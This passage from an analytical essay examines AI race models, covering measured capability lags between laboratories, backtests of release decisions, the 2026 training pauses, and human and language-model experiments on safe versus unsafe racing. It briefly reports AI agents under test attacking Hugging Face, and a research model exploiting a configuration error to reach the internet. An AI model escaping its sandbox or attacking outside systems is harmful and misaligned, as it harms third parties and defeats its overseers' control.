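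We can update the Chinese figure by applying the one-point rule to Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. The lag averaged about six months from January to August 2026, ranging from 4.4 to 7.7 months. A lag grows by a day every day until a better follower model appears, then drops suddenly. On 15 July it was 7.1 months, and the next day it fell to 4.4 when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 points. By the end of August it was back to almost six months. Anyone quoting a single reading should therefore give its date.

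National averages also hide large differences between companies. The table shows how long eight developers took to match GPT-5, calculated from the same scores.

| Developer | Months until a score of at least 150 | Months until a score within one point of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Z.ai | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Meta | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot | 8.4 | 8.4 |
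| Alibaba | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek | 11.8 | 8.5 |

Anthropic's lag changes by more than two months depending on whether Claude Opus 4.5's score of 149.97 counts as 150. A race model that gives every follower the same lag would miss the spread in lags between Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and a modeller who wanted to reproduce that spread would first have to choose a rule for near misses like this one.

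### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

The simplest model of how long a lead lasts assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the leader is equally likely to lose its place in any week, however long it has led. If the weekly rate is λ, the chance of still leading after t weeks is e^(−λt), and the median lead lasts 0.693/λ weeks. A median of seven weeks gives a λ of about 0.1 and about a 0.6 percent chance of leading for a full year.

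GPT-4's year does not by itself refute this estimate. Epoch AI's September table contains 17 completed stays, including GPT-4's, and if each had a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a year, the chance that at least one would is about 9 percent. But GPT-4's stay came before all the short ones, which suggests that leads became easier to lose as more laboratories reached the frontier.

The short stays in the lead don't fit a constant hazard well either. The 16 stays completed after GPT-4's lasted 52 days on average. A constant hazard with that average would end about four of them within two weeks, but the shortest lasted 16 days. Laboratories need time to prepare a release, so a new leader is probably less likely to be overtaken in its first few days than later.

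A more serious problem is that these figures are for AI models, while the competitors in a race model are laboratories. OpenAI led for 216 days without a break, from 16 April to 18 November 2025, but this counts as four stays because o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led in turn. If we count by laboratory, the lead changed nine times from February 2024 to June 2026 instead of 17.

| Stays completed between February 2024 and June 2026 | Number | Median | Mean | Chance of leading for a year, from the median | From the mean |
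|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By model | 16 | 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| By laboratory | 8 | 11 weeks | 15 weeks | 4% | 3% |
| By laboratory, OpenAI only | 4 | 27 weeks | 24 weeks | 26% | 11% |

Based on the mean stay in the lead, the monthly rate at which a leader loses its place is 0.59 for models, 0.29 for laboratories and 0.18 for OpenAI. Four stays are too few for a precise estimate, but a single rate for all laboratories is hard to defend because OpenAI led on 80 percent of the days in this period, while no other laboratory's completed stay lasted longer than 12 weeks.

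Frequent changes at the top can result from release timing rather than fragile leads. Suppose two laboratories improve at the same speed and each releases a model every four months, with their releases staggered by two months. The lead will change hands every two months, even though neither laboratory is really ahead.

Many of the lead changes were also by tiny margins. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, when the 90 percent intervals for both models were more than six points wide. If a laboratory has to be more than one point ahead to take the lead, the lead changes six times instead of nine, and OpenAI's first period in the lead lasts until June 2024. Under this rule, OpenAI also keeps the lead from December 2025 until at least the end of August 2026, because Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points.

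### Why release scores can mislead

Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, which tends to make the open-weight gap look too small. The error is the difference between how long the leader and the follower each wait to release a model. If the leader keeps a model private for five months and the follower for one, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of eight. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden capabilities, both firms have the same delay, so release dates would give the correct lag.

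Benchmark tuning also makes followers look closer to the leader than they are. Evidence cited by Epoch AI suggests that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones.

Followers can also copy a leader by training on its model's outputs. Epoch AI lists a model that DeepSeek based on Alibaba's Qwen and then trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's larger model, R1. A follower could do the same with a rival's outputs, but only once it has access to the rival's model. The lag is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the leader stopped releasing models, because the followers might slow down too. ECI scores don't show how much of a follower's progress comes from copying and how much from its own research.

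Revisions of the index can change who led. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven new benchmarks would feed into the ECI. In Epoch AI's spring scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, which gave Google a two-week lead in February and March 2026. In the September table, Gemini 3.1 Pro is behind GPT-5.3 Codex, and Google has no lead in those months. Claude Fable 5 rose from just below GPT-5.5 Pro in July to above it by September.

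The gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro grew from 7.8 points in the spring scores to 10.7 in the September scores. But the stricter lag on 30 April stayed at 5.4 months, because Kimi K2.6 still ranked between the same two frontier models.

Finally, a laboratory can lead in one skill and trail in another. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the general index. Astra also set a record in maths, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. In October they estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the cyber index includes benchmarks missing from the general one, so the longer lag may partly reflect the choice of tests. A modeller who thinks automated research will decide the race should probably give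 more weight to software engineering than to the general score.

### From measurements to model parameters

The measurements help set a race model's starting positions, but each model below also needs a quantity that cannot be obtained from capability scores.

| Model | What the measurements can help to set | What they leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader's advantage, Δ | How much capability a laboratory gains by giving up one unit of safety |
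| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The competitors' relative performance | Decisiveness, m |
| Han and colleagues | Who is ahead | How many rounds remain, and how much faster unsafe work is |
| Gan | The head start in months | The contest sensitivity, κ, and the prize share, π |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The gap between the two firms' capabilities | How capability affects profit, and the hazard |

In Gan's model, with the fitted κ of 0.075 a month, a four-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 1.35, and a six-month one by 1.57. The choice of lag therefore makes some difference, but the uncertainty about κ makes more. With a four-month head start, halving κ lowers the multiplier to 1.16 and doubling κ raises it to 1.82. Better data on leads would not remove that uncertainty.

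In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B its rival's. A leader with an advantage of G therefore earns e^((α+β)G) times as much as the follower, so comparing their profits gives only the sum α + β, not α and β separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm 8 points ahead earns twice as much as its rival. Then α + β is about 0.087 per point, but α could be 0.080 and β 0.007, or α 0.050 and β 0.037.

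These pairs have very different implications for safety. The kind of mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study is an equilibrium only if the hazard reaches a threshold proportional to α − β, and α − β is 0.073 for one pair and 0.013 for the other. To tell the pairs apart, we would need to know how much both firms' profits grow when they advance together, but profits could also grow at such times because customers have found new uses for AI.

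Measured lags can still affect a decision. In the earlier example, a regulator should require six more months of testing only if q, the chance that a careless foreign rival overtakes in the meantime, is below one third. Suppose the rival is the leading Chinese developer, the requirement stops the American leader from advancing, and the rival needs as many months to catch up as it is currently behind. By the one-point rule, the Chinese lag was six months or less on 53 percent of the days from January to August 2026. A regulator who knew only this would put q at 53 percent and reject the testing requirement.

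But if unreleased models put American laboratories two months further ahead than release dates suggest, the lag was longer than six months on every one of those days. By the same reasoning, q would then be zero, and the regulator should adopt the rule. Learning how long each side keeps its models private could therefore help this regulator more than a more precise index would.

The largest gap in the evidence is how a lead turns into a prize. Epoch AI's review of 2025 found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage unless it kept improving its models or offered better services. This suggests that a temporary lead is worth little today unless the company can renew it.

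Nobody has measured how much a lead in ordinary sales helps a laboratory win the final prize that some race models assume. A lead could also matter more near the end of a race. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a four-month lead amounts to less than 5 points. If AI doubled the speed of research and the leader benefited first, four months would amount to more than 9 points, and the leader could use that lead to pull further ahead.

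## Backtesting race models on what the laboratories did

Measured leads can set a race model's starting point, but they don't show whether the model describes what laboratories do next. A backtest can check this by running the model from a past date and comparing its output with what happened.

### How to run a backtest

The modeller first fixes a cut-off date, such as 1 June 2026, and sets every parameter from material published by then. Using revised data can break this rule. Epoch AI's September table, for example, no longer shows Google's brief lead in early 2026, so a modeller who used it would give the model information that nobody had in June.

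The prediction must be precise enough to be proved wrong, such as "The next leading model will go to the public on the day its developer announces it." "Competition will affect release decisions" is too vague, because almost any outcome would fit it.

The modeller then compares the prediction with a naive rule, such as predicting that laboratories will keep doing what they have been doing. Suppose laboratories released 18 of 20 models to everyone at once. A race model that gets 17 of the 20 right does worse than always predicting such a release, which would get 18 right. The race model may still be worth having if it correctly predicted both exceptions, because the naive rule misses them.

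Finally, the modeller counts every case that meets a fixed definition, including the misses.

### How hindsight gets in

Modellers who use only data from before a cutoff date can still be influenced by what they know happened later. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several laboratories became more cautious. Someone who builds a race model in December 2026 will probably include accidents that make competitors slow down. In June, the same person might have included a chip shortage instead. Every number in the December model could come from documents published before June, but the decision to include accidents would still come from knowing what happened in July.

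Hindsight can also affect which events the modeller tests, what counts as a pause, and how close a prediction has to be to count as correct. One protection is to use equations published before the events. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Han and colleagues predate anything that happened in 2026, but a modeller would still have to choose the models' parameter values.

### A model of when to release

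*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory with a new AI that can find security flaws in software. Defenders can use it to fix the flaws, and attackers to exploit them. The laboratory can release the AI to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and to everyone else some weeks later.

The game has only one laboratory, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work. Any pressure from rivals has to be part of the penalty for delay, which they set at 0.05 a week, compared with 1 a week for the damage done by an attacker exploiting an unpatched flaw.

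Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive an exploit from the patch after it ships. Each side attempts one step a week, so a step that succeeds with probability p on each attempt takes 1/p weeks on average.

If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking, attackers need about 7 weeks to find a flaw and write an exploit (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), and defenders need about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they need nearly 12 weeks, so on average the patch ships first. Early access helps because it gives defenders the better model for a while. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview makes attacks more frequent and hardly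 changes the defenders' welfare.

Nobody has measured these success probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results and other documents. To allow for disagreement among the five, they drew 150 sets of probabilities for each of four successive releases and worked out the laboratory's best choice each time. Early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the draws.

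### Scoring all four releases

Landolt and colleagues compare only the last release with what the laboratory did. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing, which matches the game's result. The other three releases are easy to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic made those models publicly available on the day they announced them. GPT-4o, the starting point, also went straight to the public, so the naive rule predicts a public release every time until a laboratory does something else.

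| New model | Draws in which early access is best | Median length of early access | What the laboratory did | Game | Naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 87% | 25 weeks | Public release | Miss | Hit |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 85% | 19 weeks | Public release | Miss | Hit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 80% | 11 weeks | Public release | Miss | Hit |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 95% | 12 weeks | Selected partners first | Hit | Miss |

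The game gets one of the four right and the naive rule gets three. Outside testers often see a model before its release, but this doesn't count as a correct prediction for the game, because the testers use the model to assess it, while the defenders in the game use it to patch software.

The game does better on a weaker prediction. Of the four models, early access is most often the best choice for Mythos Preview, the only one for which a laboratory chose it. But a random guess would pick the right model one time in four, and another of the game's outputs, the average gain in defenders' welfare, is almost twice as large for o4-mini (4.06) as for Mythos Preview (2.17).

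The length of early access is harder to score. In October 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). That is about 17 weeks, but it includes time before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April. The public release came only about two months after the announcement, in June. The table's figure of 12 weeks is for software with one flaw, and 80 percent of the draws that produced it fall between 9 and 15 weeks. With two flaws, the setting Landolt and colleagues use for their main result, the best length is 24 weeks. A modeller who chose the setting and the starting date afterwards could report either a close match or a large miss. Landolt and colleagues say their calibration identifies a beneficial strategy, not a precise duration.

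The test also had no information cut-off. The evidence given to GPT-5.1 included a benchmark from May 2026, two years after the release of GPT-4o and a month after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Landolt and colleagues present their work as a case study, so they broke none of their own rules, but the one hit is not a successful forecast.

The cost of delay also matters, but Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it. They tried a range of costs on an invented AI and chose a value at which temporary early access was best. For Mythos Preview, early access remained the best choice at every cost they examined. But the 80 to 95 percent figure holds the cost fixed and reflects only uncertainty about the success probabilities.

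### Does a mismatch count against the game?

One could reply that the game shows what a laboratory that cares about public welfare should do. The laboratory's payoff in the game is the defenders' welfare minus the cost of delay. If OpenAI and Anthropic give defenders' welfare less weight than the game does, the three public releases are grounds for criticizing the companies, not the game.

It is reasonable to read the paper as advice, but then the Mythos release is not evidence for the game either, because following advice doesn't show that the advice is good. Anyone who counts the last release as a success for the game also has to count the first three as failures.

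A modeller could make the game fit what the laboratories did by assuming that delay was more expensive for the first three releases. That may be true, since an ordinary new model earns money immediately and a rival might overtake it within weeks. But if the modeller sets a separate cost of delay for each release, the game can match almost any combination of public releases and early access.

Another repair would be a rule that laboratories give defenders early access only if an AI can carry out a network intrusion from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first to do so in a simulation, so this rule scores four out of four. The rule is plausible, but it is easy to find one that fits past events, so the real test is the next AI with that ability.

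One way to test the advice is to check whether defenders use a head start. Mozilla reportedly used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This is evidence that defenders do use a head start, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers would have exploited without one.

### Do rivals slow down when one laboratory holds back?

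*The Oracle's Gambit* does not model rival laboratories, so it cannot predict how they respond to one another. Gan's model can, but it has two equally good fits. After one laboratory shows moderate restraint, its rivals speed up slightly under one fit and slow down slightly under the other. The pauses of 2026 are a first chance to see which happens.

The table's dates for OpenAI's autumn pause come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of the Anthropic dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The Google dates come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weaker source.

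| Date in 2026 | Laboratory | Type | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Delayed release | Keeps Mythos from the public |
| August | OpenAI, Anthropic | Pauses | Each announces a pause in part of its training |
| 12 September | Anthropic, OpenAI | Statements | Amodei calls for slower development, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agrees |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Release | Claude Opus 5.5 |
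| Late September | OpenAI | Pause | Stops training its most capable models |
| 1 October | OpenAI | End of pause | Resumes training, but does not say so until 23 October |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Releases | Four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Statement | Share prospectus mentions a delay of more than a month in training the next model |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
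| 30 November | Anthropic | Delay | Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks, until January |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Statement | Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on superintelligence |

In August, two laboratories held back within weeks of each other. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But both laboratories knew about the attack on Hugging Face, and may have been responding to that rather than to each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited the attack as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

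OpenAI's September pause followed a separate incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted only about a week, which left rivals little time to respond, but they may have believed it lasted until 23 October, when OpenAI disclosed that training had resumed. As with the missile gap, a modeller has to decide whether to base the backtest on what happened or on what competitors believed. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 before OpenAI announced the pause, so that release was not a response to it.

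Anthropic's delay is a better test because it comes closer to a laboratory holding back for its own reasons. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. OpenAI replied within hours. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, which is agreement in principle but not a matching delay. Google had released the last of its four models twelve days earlier.

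These announcements suggest that rivals carried on much as before, as the naive rule predicts. But announcements and releases are poor measures of the quantity in Gan's model, the share of compute that goes to capability research. Anthropic, for example, released two models on 9 November, after it had decided to delay training the next one. UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continued.

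The expected response is also tiny. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a laboratory that finishes six weeks later has in effect cut its research share from 50 to about 39 percent. If one laboratory does this, its rivals' research shares should differ by less than two percentage points between the two versions of the model, which is too little for outsiders to detect.

It is hard even to confirm that Anthropic held back. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Tech Trenches still believes that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has begun to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, who could confirm such dates in future.

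### Other explanations for what rivals did

Laboratories that slow down after a shared incident can appear to be copying each other when each is reacting to the incident itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, a laboratory might have slowed down even if every rival had kept going. To separate the two explanations, a modeller would need a pause that followed no common shock, or a rival that learned of the incident but not of the pause.

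Release plans make rivals look unresponsive, because training and testing a frontier model takes months. Google had probably settled most of its autumn releases before Anthropic's prospectus appeared on 26 October, and any change it made in response may not be visible until 2027. A backtest should therefore look at decisions a laboratory can change quickly, such as the start of a training run, or allow several months for a response.

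Laboratories also face pressure from outside the race. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry body to test them. Either could lead several companies to hold back at once. Investors matter too. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* describes pledges that both companies made before planned share offerings. Anthropic's shares began trading eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. A company in that position may want to look careful to regulators without worrying its customers, and could change its statements more than its research.

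Competition law may make it harder to tell when a laboratory is responding to a rival. The authorities could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as collusion, so a laboratory that slows down because a rival did has a reason to explain its decision in some other way. The Chinese version of a UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

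### How few episodes there are

Laboratories have released dozens of models since 2022, nearly all of them straight to the public. The few exceptions therefore provide most of the information a backtest can use about how laboratories behave.

Cases of a laboratory holding back are rarer still. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, and Anthropic has said that it held back an early version of Claude in the same year. Neither delay was public at the time, so rivals could not respond. They also could not respond to the Mythos delay until Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026.

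The pauses from August onwards were public, but they were not independent. They involved the same few companies, all of which had the July attack in mind, and Amodei's November essay continued the argument of his September one. A cautious count gives two episodes between 2022 and 2026 in which rivals could have responded to restraint: Mythos from April, and everything after July.

Counting related pauses separately can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one race model predicts that rivals will slow down after 80 percent of pauses and another predicts 40 percent, and that a modeller considers the two equally likely. If rivals slow down after one pause, the probability of the first model rises to 67 percent. If they slow down after three independent pauses, it rises to 89 percent. But if all three slowdowns had the same cause, the modeller has seen only one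 episode, and the probability should stay near 67 percent.

In this example, five independent slowdowns in a row would raise the probability to 97 percent. At two episodes every five years, observing five would take more than twelve years, and the companies and the rules would probably have changed by then.

Two episodes can refute claims that laboratories always or never do something. Mythos Preview refutes the claim that laboratories always release their best model to everyone at once. If Anthropic's delay is real, it refutes the claim that no laboratory will postpone training unless its rivals do the same. But a race model needs estimates of how often laboratories hold back and how strongly rivals respond, and two episodes are too few to provide useful ones.

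## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

Laboratories seldom hold back, so there are few cases to study, and when several hold back at once, they may be reacting to the same incident rather than to each other. An experimenter can avoid both problems by running many small races in which players respond only to the game and to each other.

Experiments can test what a race model predicts about behaviour, such as that competitors become more careful when the danger to them is greater. Researchers can have people or language models play by the race model's rules and see whether they behave as it predicts. These experiments cannot test how likely a disaster is at a given level of care, because the experimenter chooses that probability.

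### People in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran such an experiment with the SAFE/UNSAFE model, which Han had helped create. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 depending on their results.

The software paired people at random, and each ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds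 on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

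Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered the prediction that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent. The SAFE/UNSAFE model predicts a large difference. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the model's risk threshold is 78 percent, so unsafe conduct should prevail at 60 percent and safe conduct at 90 percent.

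Players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent. If we treat the players as independent, the published figures give a 95 percent interval for the change of about 5 percentage points less Unsafe play to 7 points more. A second registered prediction also failed, because people's choices in a gambling task before the race did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

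After seeing that behaviour differed from the model's predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Unsafe play was more common in this version, at 64.0 percent, and the difference from each of the other versions was barely statistically significant. But the three versions ran at different times and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. The differences in unsafe play were no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and gambling choices.

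### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe (95 percent interval 1.3 to 2.7). An increase of that size would, for example, raise a probability of 50 percent to 65 percent.

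The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.3 times as high for each step behind, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.8. The effect was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The same equation implies that players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were slightly less likely to choose it again if they were behind.

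Unsafe choices also move a player ahead, so people who like to take risks tend to be in front, which could hide an effect of falling behind. Opponents' choices also partly respond to what the player did earlier. A computer opponent that followed a script would separate these explanations.

The experiment also cannot show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival.

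### What the results mean for the SAFE/UNSAFE model

The results support the model's assumption that some competitors respond to what their rival did last. In the original model, these players always start with Safe, but many participants started with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy that does this. The strategy is appealing because a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step against someone who always plays Safe, and in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, the chance of a setback is less than 7 percent.

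The results contradict the predicted switch from unsafe to safe conduct, even when the model is adapted to the experiment. With the experiment's own rules and the extra strategy, the model still predicts 98 percent Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 2 percent at 90 percent. Han and colleagues' original version differed from the experiment in that it had 100 rounds, a much larger prize and a chance that others would discover unsafe conduct.

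Fernández Domingos and Han brought the model closer to the data by changing how strongly players copy success. In the model, the probability of copying someone who earns d more points is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). When β is 2, a player is almost certain to copy someone who earns 20 points more, but at the best-fitting value of 0.01 the probability is only 55 percent. If copying were completely random, the four strategies would be equally common on average and half of all choices would be Unsafe, whatever the risk. Lowering β therefore moves the predictions towards the middling rates in the data, but the calibrated model loses the sharp switch that made the original informative.

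A better defence is that the model describes where a population ends up after many rounds of copying, while each participant played one race and never saw how other pairs did. If the same people had played dozens of races, they might have learned to be careful at 90 percent. This defence is fair, but it makes the model less relevant to AI, because laboratories may get only one race to the most powerful systems, with no earlier ones to learn from.

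### Language models in the same race

A team that included Fernández Domingos and Han then had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 340 people with seven models, each of which played against copies of itself and provided 60 sets of choices. Five were lightweight models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The table shows how often each player chose Unsafe. The figures for people leave out the first round.

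| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the extended model, β = 2 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. At those two levels, its choices were much closer to the theory's predictions than people's were.

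GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people on average, but its races unfolded differently. The researchers grouped all the players' first five rounds by similarity and found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while 52 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's runs fitted none of them. Every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns. Some of this contrast is unsurprising, since 340 different people are likely to vary more than 60 runs of the same model.

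A language model can also make legal moves without following the game. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time, how a choice would change that state 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The paper reports no such test for the seven models, which did not include Qwen and may be much better at this.

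The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. They also say that language models do not replace human participants.

### Language models as stand-ins for decision-makers

Neither Gemini 3 Flash nor GPT-5-nano played the SAFE/UNSAFE game as people did, which a modeller could not have known without the human experiment. Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe play fell by 18 points when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 percent, so a modeller who tested only that model might have reported that competitors respond to danger much as the theory predicts. A modeller who tested only GPT-5-nano might have concluded that competitors are very careful at either level of risk and hardly respond to the increase.

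Experiments on language models may often falsely confirm effects that people don't show. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison of language models with 156 published human studies. Depending on the model, the language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. If a single model had both rates, it would find an effect about equally often whether or not people showed one, so we would learn almost nothing about people from its positive results.

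Other comparisons are more favourable. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that language models consistently reproduced the direction of the main effects in one type of experiment, but not their size. A race model must also get the size right, because a regulator's decision can depend on how strongly a rival responds.

Describing the person each simulated player represents may not make the player more realistic. In the race game, telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference. Descriptions had too little effect in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared simulated teams with 214 national security experts and found broad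 agreement overall, but the simulated teams behaved much the same even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, GPT-5.1 played five security experts. Differences among the five may reflect how the model responds to descriptions rather than how much real experts disagree.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two sounder uses of language models. In exploratory work, a researcher can run a planned experiment on models first, to find confusing instructions or choose between designs, and then test people. In statistical calibration, people and a model answer some of the same questions, and the researcher uses the differences to correct the model's answers to many more. Under explicit assumptions, this gives unbiased and more precise estimates for the people sampled. But to estimate how heads of laboratories would behave, the researcher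 would need answers from them, and there are few to ask.

### From volunteers to laboratories and governments

The human experiment is also limited because small payments stand in for what a laboratory has at stake. A setback cost a winner at most about £2.40, while a laboratory could lose its business. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or might make the prize harder to resist.

Participants also decided alone, within two minutes. A laboratory has a board, investors and safety staff who may disagree, and a government has ministries and voters. Such organisations might correct a rash decision, or they might be slower to respond to a rival's caution.

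The players knew the rules, including the exact formula for the risk, and could see their opponent's choices and progress, whereas laboratories know none of this with confidence. Each pair played anonymously for about nine rounds, so the players had no reputation to protect, and they could not negotiate.

Only winners risk a setback, so losing can be the better result, which makes the 90 percent version especially unlike an AI race. In a nine-round race between a player who always chooses Unsafe and one who starts with Safe and then copies the other player, the first wins but keeps only about 12 points on average once the risk of a setback is included. The second loses and keeps 17. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster harms everyone, so a team gains no protection by coming second. The experiment therefore doesn't test how people respond to a shared danger.

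Role-play exercises resemble real organisations more closely. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI, players act as leaders of companies and states. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were much less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, and that even confident players may not have been accurate.

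Al-Ubaydli and List argue in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that we cannot draw strong conclusions about how laboratory results carry over to the field until more field experiments connect the two settings. By that standard, the factor of 1.8 for an opponent's Unsafe choice should not be used in a model of OpenAI and Google. Correcting it would take a field experiment that randomly assigned careful or careless rivals to real AI companies, which nobody can run.

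The psychologist Douglas Mook replied to this kind of criticism by arguing that many experiments are meant to test a theory's predictions about behavior in the laboratory, not to predict behavior outside it, and that an artificial setting is no defect for that purpose. If someone claims that any competitors facing these payoffs will become careful once the private risk is high enough, volunteers who face the payoffs and do not become careful are a counterexample, even though their behavior cannot show how strongly a real AI lab would respond.

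A defender of the claim can still argue that AI laboratories differ from the players because they have more at stake or more time to think. The claim then no longer covers all competitors, and the defender has to say which difference matters. Researchers could test several possible differences by raising the prize, letting teams decide, or having the same people play many races.

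## Whether behaviour observed now will hold under new conditions

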